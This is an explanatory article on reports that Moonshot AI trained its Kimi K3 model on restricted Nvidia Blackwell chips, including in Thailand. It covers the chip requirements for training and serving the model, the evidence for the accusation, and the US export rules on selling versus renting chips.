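# The reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

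## Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 and the Nvidia chips in question

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of AI models. On July 16, 2026, it released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American systems in early tests. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia chips and had copied an American model to build K3, according to *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (The Next Web, 2026). The chips are from Blackwell, a generation of AI processors that US rules bar Nvidia from selling to Chinese firms.

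Later press reports gave further accounts of where Moonshot got its computing power. Headlines often conflate owning banned chips, renting them in another country, and smuggling them into China. US law treats these three acts differently, and the evidence for each is also different.

### The company

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 and is its chief executive. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, among the company's backers. In May 2026 Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Its annual recurring revenue was then a little over $200 million, so investors were paying mostly for what they expected of later models. The Next Web reported that by late July Moonshot was trying to close another round at a valuation of up to $50 billion. It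 plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot publishes the weights (the numbers a model has learned) of its main models so other companies can run the models on their own machines. Well before K3, American firms were doing this. Gordon mentions the coding startup Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work.

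### The release of Kimi K3 and the reaction to it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was the largest open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek V4, from a rival Chinese laboratory, has 1.6 trillion. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Moonshot offered K3 through its own apps and as a paid service from July 16, and published the weights on July 27 with a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

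In its release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance and acknowledged a "noticeable gap" in user experience. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 below both. It gave K3 57.1 points on its Intelligence Index, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures collected by codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7, and the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

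K3 came first on some tasks. Arena, a company that asks people to choose the better of two anonymous answers, found that developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that result within hours of the release, but warned that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate how well the model did ordinary work.

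A few of Moonshot's own comparisons also need careful interpretation. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. But according to a footnote in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Fable 5 triggered "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks. In a fallback, Anthropic's safeguards send a request to a weaker model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

K3 is no longer at the frontier. By early December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and Moonshot had a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

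The timing of the July release surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Gordon. Washington had spent years restricting China's supply of advanced chips, expecting a shortage of computing to hold its AI companies back, yet Moonshot was only a few points behind the leaders. The US government had also recently put temporary export controls on Fable itself and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Such controls achieve less when a Chinese company offers a model of similar strength as a free download. Gordon thought the episode could lead to either looser rules to keep American companies ahead or harsher ones against China.

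Investors worried that the enormous sums going into AI data centres might not pay off if customers could get nearly the same work from K3, at $15 per million tokens of output, as from Fable 5, at $50. On July 17 the South Korean and Taiwanese markets closed more than 6% down and Japan's fell 4% (*US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances*, 2026). Nvidia's shares were down more than 2% before the New York market opened. The market analyst Tony Sycamore calculated that the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both unlisted, had fallen by $314 billion (*Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, 2026).

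The sell-off had causes other than K3. The chip manufacturer TSMC had just announced a larger spending plan than investors expected, and tension in the Middle East was pushing up the price of oil, according to 卜's article *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article also cites Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs, who asked how a Chinese laboratory that could not match the largest Western training runs had closed the gap so fast. He credited better model design, synthetic data and improved methods in the later stages of training. His explanation assumes that Moonshot was short of computing power. On July 20 it was still unclear to outsiders which chips the company had used.

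### Why training and inference need so many chips

AI companies use chips mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips process trillions of tokens of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters to improve its predictions. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. Both jobs are too big for one server, and training is harder to split across many.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters. During training, each parameter took two bytes of memory and the running total of corrections to it took another four, for a total of about 6 terabytes across the model. A single H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so the team divided the model among 256 chips, in 32 servers of eight. Each chip held about 30 gigabytes of this data, which left some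 room for intermediate results. At six bytes per parameter, K3 would need about 17 terabytes.

Memory sets only the minimum. Speed raises the number much further. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At that rate, training K2 would take more than eleven months on 256 chips and about six weeks on 2,048. These are rough estimates based on the model's published size, and Moonshot's real schedule may have been different. The difference matters to companies because a model released a year late competes with much stronger ones. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of A.X K1, a smaller Korean model, expanded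 their cluster from 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips to stay on schedule.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Each one holds a slice of the model and works on a slice of the data, and after every step they must combine their results before the next step can begin. If the connections are slow, expensive processors sit idle. K2's servers used Nvidia's high-speed links between the eight chips inside each machine, and eight network connections of 400 gigabits per second from each machine to the others. A thousand chips in one well-connected building are therefore more useful for training than a thousand chips spread across several cities.

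Inference is less demanding than training, but K3 is still hard to serve. Each token uses only a few percent of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, but the chips must keep all of them in memory because the next token may use different ones. Although Moonshot compressed the finished parameters to about four bits each, a copy of its published files still takes up 1.56 terabytes. The company recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more linked chips. One group can serve many people at once, but far from all of Moonshot's customers. Fifty groups of 64 would take 3,200 chips.

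Moonshot ran into this limit within days. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that new users arrived so quickly that the company suspended new subscriptions for lack of computing capacity. The shortage is good evidence that Moonshot had too few chips for inference in July. It is weaker evidence about training, since a company may lose access to the chips it trained on, or reserve them for its next model.

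Training and inference also overlap. Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the successful attempts guide further changes to its parameters. Producing those attempts is inference, and chips that are poor at ordinary training can do it reasonably well.

### The Nvidia chips

Five Nvidia products come up repeatedly in the reports about Moonshot. The H800, H20 and H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The B300 and GB300 are later, more powerful versions of Blackwell. Suppliers usually sell B300s in servers of eight. A GB300 system combines the same kind of chip with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, usually with 72 AI chips per rack.

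The speeds below are for a single AI chip, in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a standard format for training. They are rounded from Nvidia's specifications. The last column only outlines the US rules.

| Chip | Generation | Speed | Memory | Did US rules allow sale to China in mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Hopper | about 990 | 80 GB | Only with a licence; free sale ended in October 2023 |
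| H20 | Hopper | about 150 | 96 GB | Yes, with a licence |
| H200 | Hopper | about 990 | 141 GB | Yes, with a licence, case by case |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 2,250 | up to 288 GB | No |
| GB300 | Blackwell | about 2,500 | up to 288 GB | No |

Nvidia built the H800 and the H20 to satisfy successive versions of the US rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, the standard Hopper chip, but has slower connections to other chips. The H20 has fast connections and plenty of memory but calculates much more slowly. Matching the raw computing speed of one H200 takes between six and seven H20s, so the H20 is a poor choice for training a large model. It does better at inference, where chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory.

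The B300 is more than twice as fast as the best Hopper chip, and its memory matters almost as much for a model of K3's size. A server with eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model with space to spare, while eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes, too little for K3's files. A company with enough H800s or H200s, and enough time, could still do the same calculations without Blackwell.

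### What Moonshot had said about its hardware

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, an unremarkable choice. Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence until October 2023, and Chinese companies had bought them in large numbers by then.

Moonshot's managers also liked to say that the company made do with less. "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, as quoted by Gordon. Zhang said that this constraint had forced the company to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. The K3 release partly fits this account. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as K2's did. But a company that improves its methods still gains from more hardware, and Zhang was speaking months before K3 came out.

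Moonshot ran one of its published K3 benchmarks on H20s, although the official version specifies H100s, and adjusted another for the H20, according to Moonshot AI's model card. A further test used H200s and processors from a supplier other than Nvidia. The company therefore had access to at least some of these chips by July 2026, although testing a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Moonshot also reportedly ran K3 for its users on H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026).

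Officials and journalists have since described three other sources of computing for K3:

- Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers equipped with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand.
- The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had used Blackwell servers in the data centres of two Chinese firms.
- Other press reports described a large cluster of older Nvidia chips that Moonshot obtained from Alibaba, one of its investors.

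## The White House accusation and the servers in Thailand

Michael Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X on Wednesday, July 22, 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Most of what news outlets quoted from the post concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios wrote that the US government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. On chips, Quartz quoted him as writing that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand ..."

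Those words contain three claims: that Moonshot obtained servers, that it used chips in Thailand, and that the purpose was probably training. Later accounts often combined them into one.

### What Kratsios claimed and what he left out

"Acquired" suggests that Moonshot obtained the servers for itself, most likely by buying them, and Tom's Hardware read the word that way. Kratsios did not give the number of servers, the seller, the date or the place. At 72 chips per rack, his description would fit two racks (144 chips) or 200 racks (14,400 chips). Two racks would be useful for experiments, while 200 could support a major training run.

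It is also unclear whether the servers that Moonshot acquired were the ones in Thailand. Chiacu, writing for Reuters, reported that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. Saleem (2026), in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash*, described some servers that Moonshot owned and additional GB300s that it accessed in Thailand. Saleem's reading fits the wording a little better because Kratsios used two different verbs and mentioned Thailand only with the second, but the wording of a short social media post is weak evidence.

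"Accessed" is a weaker word. It means only that Moonshot used the chips, which it could have owned, rented or borrowed. Kratsios did not name the data centre, its owner or the company that gave Moonshot access. He also gave no dates. Moonshot had finished K3 by mid-July, so if it first used the Thai chips in June, for example, they could have contributed little to K3 and might have been for a later model.

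The word "likely" shows that Kratsios was giving a judgement about what the chips were for. He named K3 when he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but his claim about the chips refers only to "its AI models". Some outlets went further than he did. Saleem wrote that Moonshot had used the Thai chips to train K3, and OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* attributes to Kratsios a statement that Moonshot trained K3 at a data centre in Thailand.

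Moonshot could also plausibly have used the chips for inference. It was short of inference capacity in July, and one GB300 rack is slightly bigger than the smallest group of chips it recommends for running K3. Evidence that Moonshot had used GB300s would therefore not by itself show that it had trained anything on them.

### The evidence and the responses

Kratsios published no evidence for his claims, as The Next Web pointed out. Saleem's article originally said the government had "solid evidence" but now says "information". A note at the end says the change follows Kratsios's own "re-characterization".

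Without published evidence, nobody outside the government can check the accusation. It could still be true, since officials can have good reasons for withholding evidence, such as protecting an intelligence source or an open investigation. The government's own inquiries were also unfinished. In the same week, after Kratsios had publicly stated that Moonshot was accessing advanced American chips, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, told The Information that BIS was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were doing so.

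Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and neither, at first, did the Chinese embassy in Washington. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang later called the comments "entirely unfounded", according to the fuller Reuters report in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Liu accused people in the United States of "smearing" China's AI industry and defended China's record on intellectual property. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Liu made a general denial but did not mention chips or Thailand, or offer another account of where Moonshot got its computing power.

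The Thai government has not responded publicly, as far as is known. Thairath Online's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Startup Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's AI Model Technology* (2026), a Thai news report from the day after the post, includes Liu's denial but no comment from a Thai official. This silence is hard to interpret because data centre operators rarely publish customer lists, and Thai officials may not have known who was using the machines.

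### Later reports of a channel in Southeast Asia

The best support for the Thai claim came eight days later, on July 30, when Bloomberg reported that a person familiar with Moonshot had confirmed that the company had a way to access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. According to The Next Web, the person did not say whether Moonshot was renting the chips or buying them. The difference matters because renting was generally legal at the time and buying was not.

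Bloomberg's source seems to have known about Moonshot's business directly, so the report is more than a repetition of the White House's claim. But the source is one anonymous person, who confirmed less than Kratsios had alleged. The source referred to a region and to Blackwell chips in general, while Kratsios had named a country and a particular product, the GB300. The reported confirmation also includes no number of chips and does not connect the channel to K3.

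The Information separately reported, citing three people, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells, and said this confirmed part of Kratsios's post. The report makes it more likely that Blackwell chips contributed to K3, but it is not good evidence that the ones in Thailand did. The Information's sources also described Blackwell servers inside China, which could account for the training on their own.

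Moonshot's later dealings show that Thailand was not the only possible location. In November 2026, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* that the company had dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after Washington announced new limits on remote access. Bloomberg's source in July could have meant Indonesia, or more than one country.

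Moonshot was looking further away as well. It was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more AI chips, according to a CNBC report that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* summarises. It wanted those clusters mainly for inference, though it also asked about capacity for training. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted that US law did not yet restrict cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. ("Neoclouds" are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

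The Indonesian and European talks became public months after K3 came out, so they cannot show how Moonshot trained it. But they make the Thai claim more believable, because they show that Moonshot was willing to spend heavily on chips abroad.

### Thai companies and data centres

No official or news report has publicly identified the Thai site Kratsios meant, and no known prosecution concerns Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand. However, readers could easily connect Moonshot to several Thai businesses that have appeared in reports about Nvidia chips.

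The best-known case involves OBON, a Bangkok company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, over an alleged scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The indictment identifies a Southeast Asian buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified the buyer as OBON, citing people familiar with the matter, who said Super Micro had sold it $2.5 billion worth of servers, some of which had allegedly gone to Alibaba. Thairath Online's *Thai Company Linked to Smuggling Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) reported that OBON had a registered capital of just 100 million baht, about $3 million.

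All three defendants pleaded not guilty. When Bloomberg published its report in May, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that grew out of OBON, said it was not involved.

Alibaba supplies Moonshot with computing power, but there is no published evidence that servers went from OBON to Alibaba and then to Moonshot. Bloomberg's article does not mention Moonshot, and the link between OBON and Alibaba rests on anonymous sources.

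The dates also fit poorly, because most of the servers in the OBON case were probably older models than the ones Kratsios described. Nvidia's partners delivered the first GB300 systems only in July 2025. BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 the next month, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

The OBON case also involves different conduct. Prosecutors allege that servers passed through Southeast Asia on their way to China, whereas Kratsios described the use of chips in Thailand itself. The case is more useful for showing how hard it can be to establish where servers are. According to the indictment, one defendant set up dummy servers in warehouses to prepare for a Super Micro compliance review.

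Thailand has, or will soon have, data centres with the right sort of equipment. W.Media's *Ready for Service* (2026), published in August, describes a cluster of B300 and GB300 chips that a company called Freyr AI was developing there. The project shows that a GB300 cluster in Thailand is plausible, but no report links Freyr AI to Moonshot.

Chinese involvement in the region's data centres is extensive but hard to measure. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, at 32% to 63%. That range is too wide to help identify one customer at one site.

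### How a Chinese company can use chips in another country

A company in Beijing can train a model in Thailand without moving any chips or many people. The details vary, but the process usually goes roughly like this:

1. **A company outside China buys the servers.** The buyer may be an independent cloud provider, a local partner or a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. US officials were already examining the subsidiary route before Kratsios's post, according to The Next Web.
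2. **A data centre installs them.** It provides the building, electricity, cooling and network connections. The data centre operator may own none of the servers inside.
3. **The Chinese company arranges to use them.** If it does not control the servers through a subsidiary, it signs a contract for computing time. For a large training run, it would normally reserve a fixed group of chips for weeks or months, because other customers' work would interrupt the run.
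4. **It sends its software and training data to the site.** The data can travel over a network or on hard drives. Saleem reported that Chinese engineers often carry drives to countries on good terms with the US.
5. **Engineers log in from China.** They start the training run, monitor its progress and restart it when a machine fails.
6. **The company copies the finished model back.** The servers stay where they are and can begin another job.

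The amounts of data are manageable. At four bytes per token, the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train K2 come to 62 terabytes, which would fit on three or four large hard drives. A connection of one gigabit per second, which is available to many homes, could transfer K3's published files in about three and a half hours:

1.56 trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 billion bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

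Distance does not slow the training down much either, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre. The engineers in Beijing mostly send commands and receive measurements of the run, so a delay of a fraction of a second makes no practical difference.

The arrangement becomes harder to trace when one company leases capacity to another. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes gained access to restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas, then leased that capacity to customers in China, according to The Next Web. For example, a Singaporean company might own servers in Bangkok and rent them to a Chinese cloud company, which sells the computing time to a laboratory in Beijing. The export papers would name the Singaporean buyer. The data centre's operator might know about the cloud company but not the laboratory. The laboratory would have a contract only with the cloud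 company, and might not know which country the chips were in.

Ordinary commercial projects can be just as international. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a Japanese company's plan to buy 587 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and install them near Bangkok for an American customer. Nothing connects this project to Moonshot or suggests it is improper. But someone who knew only where the servers were, or only who owned them, would be unlikely to guess who was using them.

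For the same reason, shipping records could not settle Kratsios's claim about Thailand, though they can show that GB300s reached the country. To find out whether Moonshot used them, an investigator would need contracts, payment records, login records or a witness who had seen the work. If the chips passed through several leases, one company's records might not be enough.

### Why "smuggled" does not describe the Thai claim

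In this dispute, smuggling means bringing controlled chips into China without the required US licence. Kratsios said the GB300s that Moonshot accessed were in Thailand. His claim would be true even if the chips arrived there from the manufacturer, ran there and never left, and every company that bought and sold them followed the export rules.

Several different arrangements could lie behind a report that a Chinese laboratory had used or obtained Blackwell chips:

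| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Do the chips enter China? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory rents chips in Thailand from a foreign cloud company | The foreign company | No |
| A Chinese cloud company rents chips in Thailand and leases them on to the laboratory | A foreign company | No |
| The laboratory buys servers, directly or through a subsidiary, and keeps them in Thailand | The laboratory or its subsidiary | No |
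| A Thai company buys servers and sends them on to China | A company in China | Yes |

The first three arrangements fit Kratsios's statement that Moonshot "accessed GB300s in Thailand". The third could break US rules on sales to Chinese companies, but only the fourth, which resembles the allegations in the OBON case, would be smuggling into China.

The claim that Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers is more open to interpretation, because Kratsios did not say where they were. The third arrangement could apply if they were in Thailand, but if they were in China, smuggling would be a likely explanation for how they got there.

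Reports of Blackwell servers inside China do not settle the matter. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information's sources described machines with eight chips each. GB300s usually come in 72-chip racks. The documents Stan described, which Moonshot disputes, concern B300 servers and a rental agreement from August, after Kratsios published his post.

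## What US export rules forbade when Kimi K3 was trained

While Moonshot was training K3, US export rules controlled who could receive advanced chips but generally not who could use them over a network. Moonshot could not legally buy Blackwell servers anywhere without a US licence, which it had almost no chance of getting, but it could generally rent the same servers in Thailand.

The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They apply to the goods, whatever the seller's nationality. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips using American technology, so the chips remain subject to the rules after they leave the factory. A Thai reseller needs a licence for a restricted sale, just as Nvidia does.

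### The performance thresholds

BIS set the main thresholds in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. They depend chiefly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for sale to China. At 16 bits, a B300 scores about 36,000 (2,250 × 16), more than seven times the threshold. Its official score is higher because the calculation uses the number format that gives the largest result, and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The H200 and H800 score about 15,800.

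The rules also use performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area, to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is high enough.

The first version of the controls, from October 2022, covered only chips with both high speed and fast connections, so the H800's slower connections kept it outside them. BIS then dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under control. Nvidia's next design, the H20, scores 2,368 (148 × 16), below the 2,400 at which the 2023 rule would have covered a chip of its size.

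The "ban" on Blackwell chips is a licence requirement. Exporters may apply, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement is set by regulation, so an administration can loosen it without a vote in Congress, as the Trump administration did for the H200 in January 2026.

### The headquarters test

The 2022 controls depended on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, for instance, and buy them there. The 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17 of that year, also requires exporters to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

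Moonshot's headquarters are in Beijing, so the test covers the company and any subsidiary it might have in Thailand, but not a Thai cloud company with Thai owners. Such a company could generally buy GB300s without a licence until November 2026, when BIS began requiring one for shipments to Thailand under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that restricted renting.

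For about a year, exporters had some reason to doubt that the headquarters test was still in force. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same part of the regulations as the new requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some companies then asked whether the older headquarters test had lapsed too.

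BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said that the test still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that exporters should continue to apply for licences. The guidance did not formally change the rules, but it made it very hard for sellers to claim later that they had thought sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries were legal.

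The guidance did not restrict renting chips to Chinese customers. BIS also said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". This did not excuse the original sales, and BIS reminded companies in the same document how to report their own violations.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year when the rules were in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* repeated a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported only that Blackwell chips might have reached such subsidiaries for almost a year and that the number was unclear.

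Moonshot released K3 less than seven weeks after the May 31 guidance, so it had probably arranged most of the chips for the main training run before the guidance came out. A dealer that sold GB300 servers to a Moonshot subsidiary in Thailand in February 2026, for example, would have needed a licence on BIS's reading of the rule, but it could argue that it had honestly misunderstood the rule. A dealer that shipped the servers into China could not make that argument, because nobody had suggested that the controls on China itself had lapsed.

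### The rental gap

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information move from one place or person to another. Renting computing time did not fit that idea, because the chips do not move.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries they could not have shipped the chips to.

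News reports disagreed about whether Moonshot's use of the chips broke US export rules. The Next Web wrote that the conduct Kratsios described, including the use of chips in Thailand, had breached them. Tom's Hardware wrote that buying Blackwell chips was illegal but renting them was "apparently fair game". Tom's Hardware's account fits BIS's published opinions better, though The Next Web would be right if Moonshot had bought the chips it used in Thailand.

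Renting chips still carried some legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that existing rules on weapons and military intelligence could apply to cloud companies. An exporter might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if it knew the operator would use them to train AI models for a Chinese company, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered Americans who supported such training. To apply these rules to a company that rented chips to Moonshot, investigators would need evidence about the purpose of the models. Showing that a commercial chatbot had some possible military uses would probably not be enough.

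An earlier theory of liability rested on the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of certain very large models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (January 2025) warned that a cloud company that trained such a model for a customer could be liable for aiding a violation if the customer then exported the weights without a licence. It advised cloud companies to ask their customers about their plans.

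This theory is hard to apply to K3. The control on weights covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under the usual rule of thumb, a model with 104 billion active parameters would reach that level only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. The control also exempted models whose developers published the weights, as Moonshot did. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

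BIS itself raised a more serious doubt in November 2026, when it restricted remote access and also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that had served Chinese companies remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The headquarters test gives BIS one possible argument, because it covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Thai company bought 5,000 GB300s after contracting to reserve them all for Moonshot, BIS might say that the chips had been for Moonshot from the start. The Thai company would reply that it owned the chips, and that BIS had treated cloud computing as outside the rules since 2009. No court is known to have decided the question.

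### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear authority over renting chips. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the list of activities that the department may regulate, alongside exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Journalists often describe it less exactly, as treating remote access like an export.

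The US House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce has determined could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. It includes both negligent and deliberate access, but a separate clause keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal cases.

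The bill would not itself ban Chinese companies from renting Blackwell chips, because the Commerce Department would still have to write regulations saying which chips and customers needed a licence. The department wrote such a rule in November 2026 under its existing powers, so the bill would now mainly give remote-access controls a firmer legal basis. Neither measure could make Moonshot criminally liable for renting chips earlier that year.

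The bill was not law in early December 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee after the House passed it, and Policy Soup's legislation-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August.

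Similar language may also reach the president through the annual defence bill. On July 17, the day after K3's release, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* a move to add three other chip bills to it. On December 3, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for a set of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would also address remote access, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Public reports do not make clear whether its remote-access provisions repeat the House bill's text. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Faisal's article appeared on December 4.

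### The H200 and the H20

Moonshot reportedly also used Hopper chips, which the US treated more leniently in 2026. Since January 15, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200s to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below a separate limit. The H200 qualifies, but the B300 is over both limits.

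Among other requirements, exporters must show that there are enough of the chips for American customers, and a US laboratory must test each shipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The computing power they send to China may not exceed half of what they sell for use in the US. The policy also coincided with a new US tariff on chips of this class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

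An applicant for an H200 export licence must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS could therefore find out about remote users through the terms of a licence, although its rules did not otherwise cover renting. If Alibaba had obtained H200s under such a licence and planned to rent them to Moonshot, the list should have included Moonshot.

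The licensed trade did not last the year. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence by early December, Faisal reported.

Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told it that it would need one. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. Tom's Hardware wrote in July 2026 that trade laws did not block the H20. That is a reasonable summary of the US rules, although Nvidia still needed a licence.

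### Who would have broken the law

Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips is mainly responsible for getting a licence. A buyer can also be liable, for example if it gives a false name to obtain them or otherwise helps cause the violation. A rule known as General Prohibition Ten also forbids anyone to buy, store, use or finance controlled goods knowing that someone broke the export rules in supplying them. BIS reads this rule broadly. In May 2025 it warned companies that using certain Huawei chips anywhere in the world could violate it.

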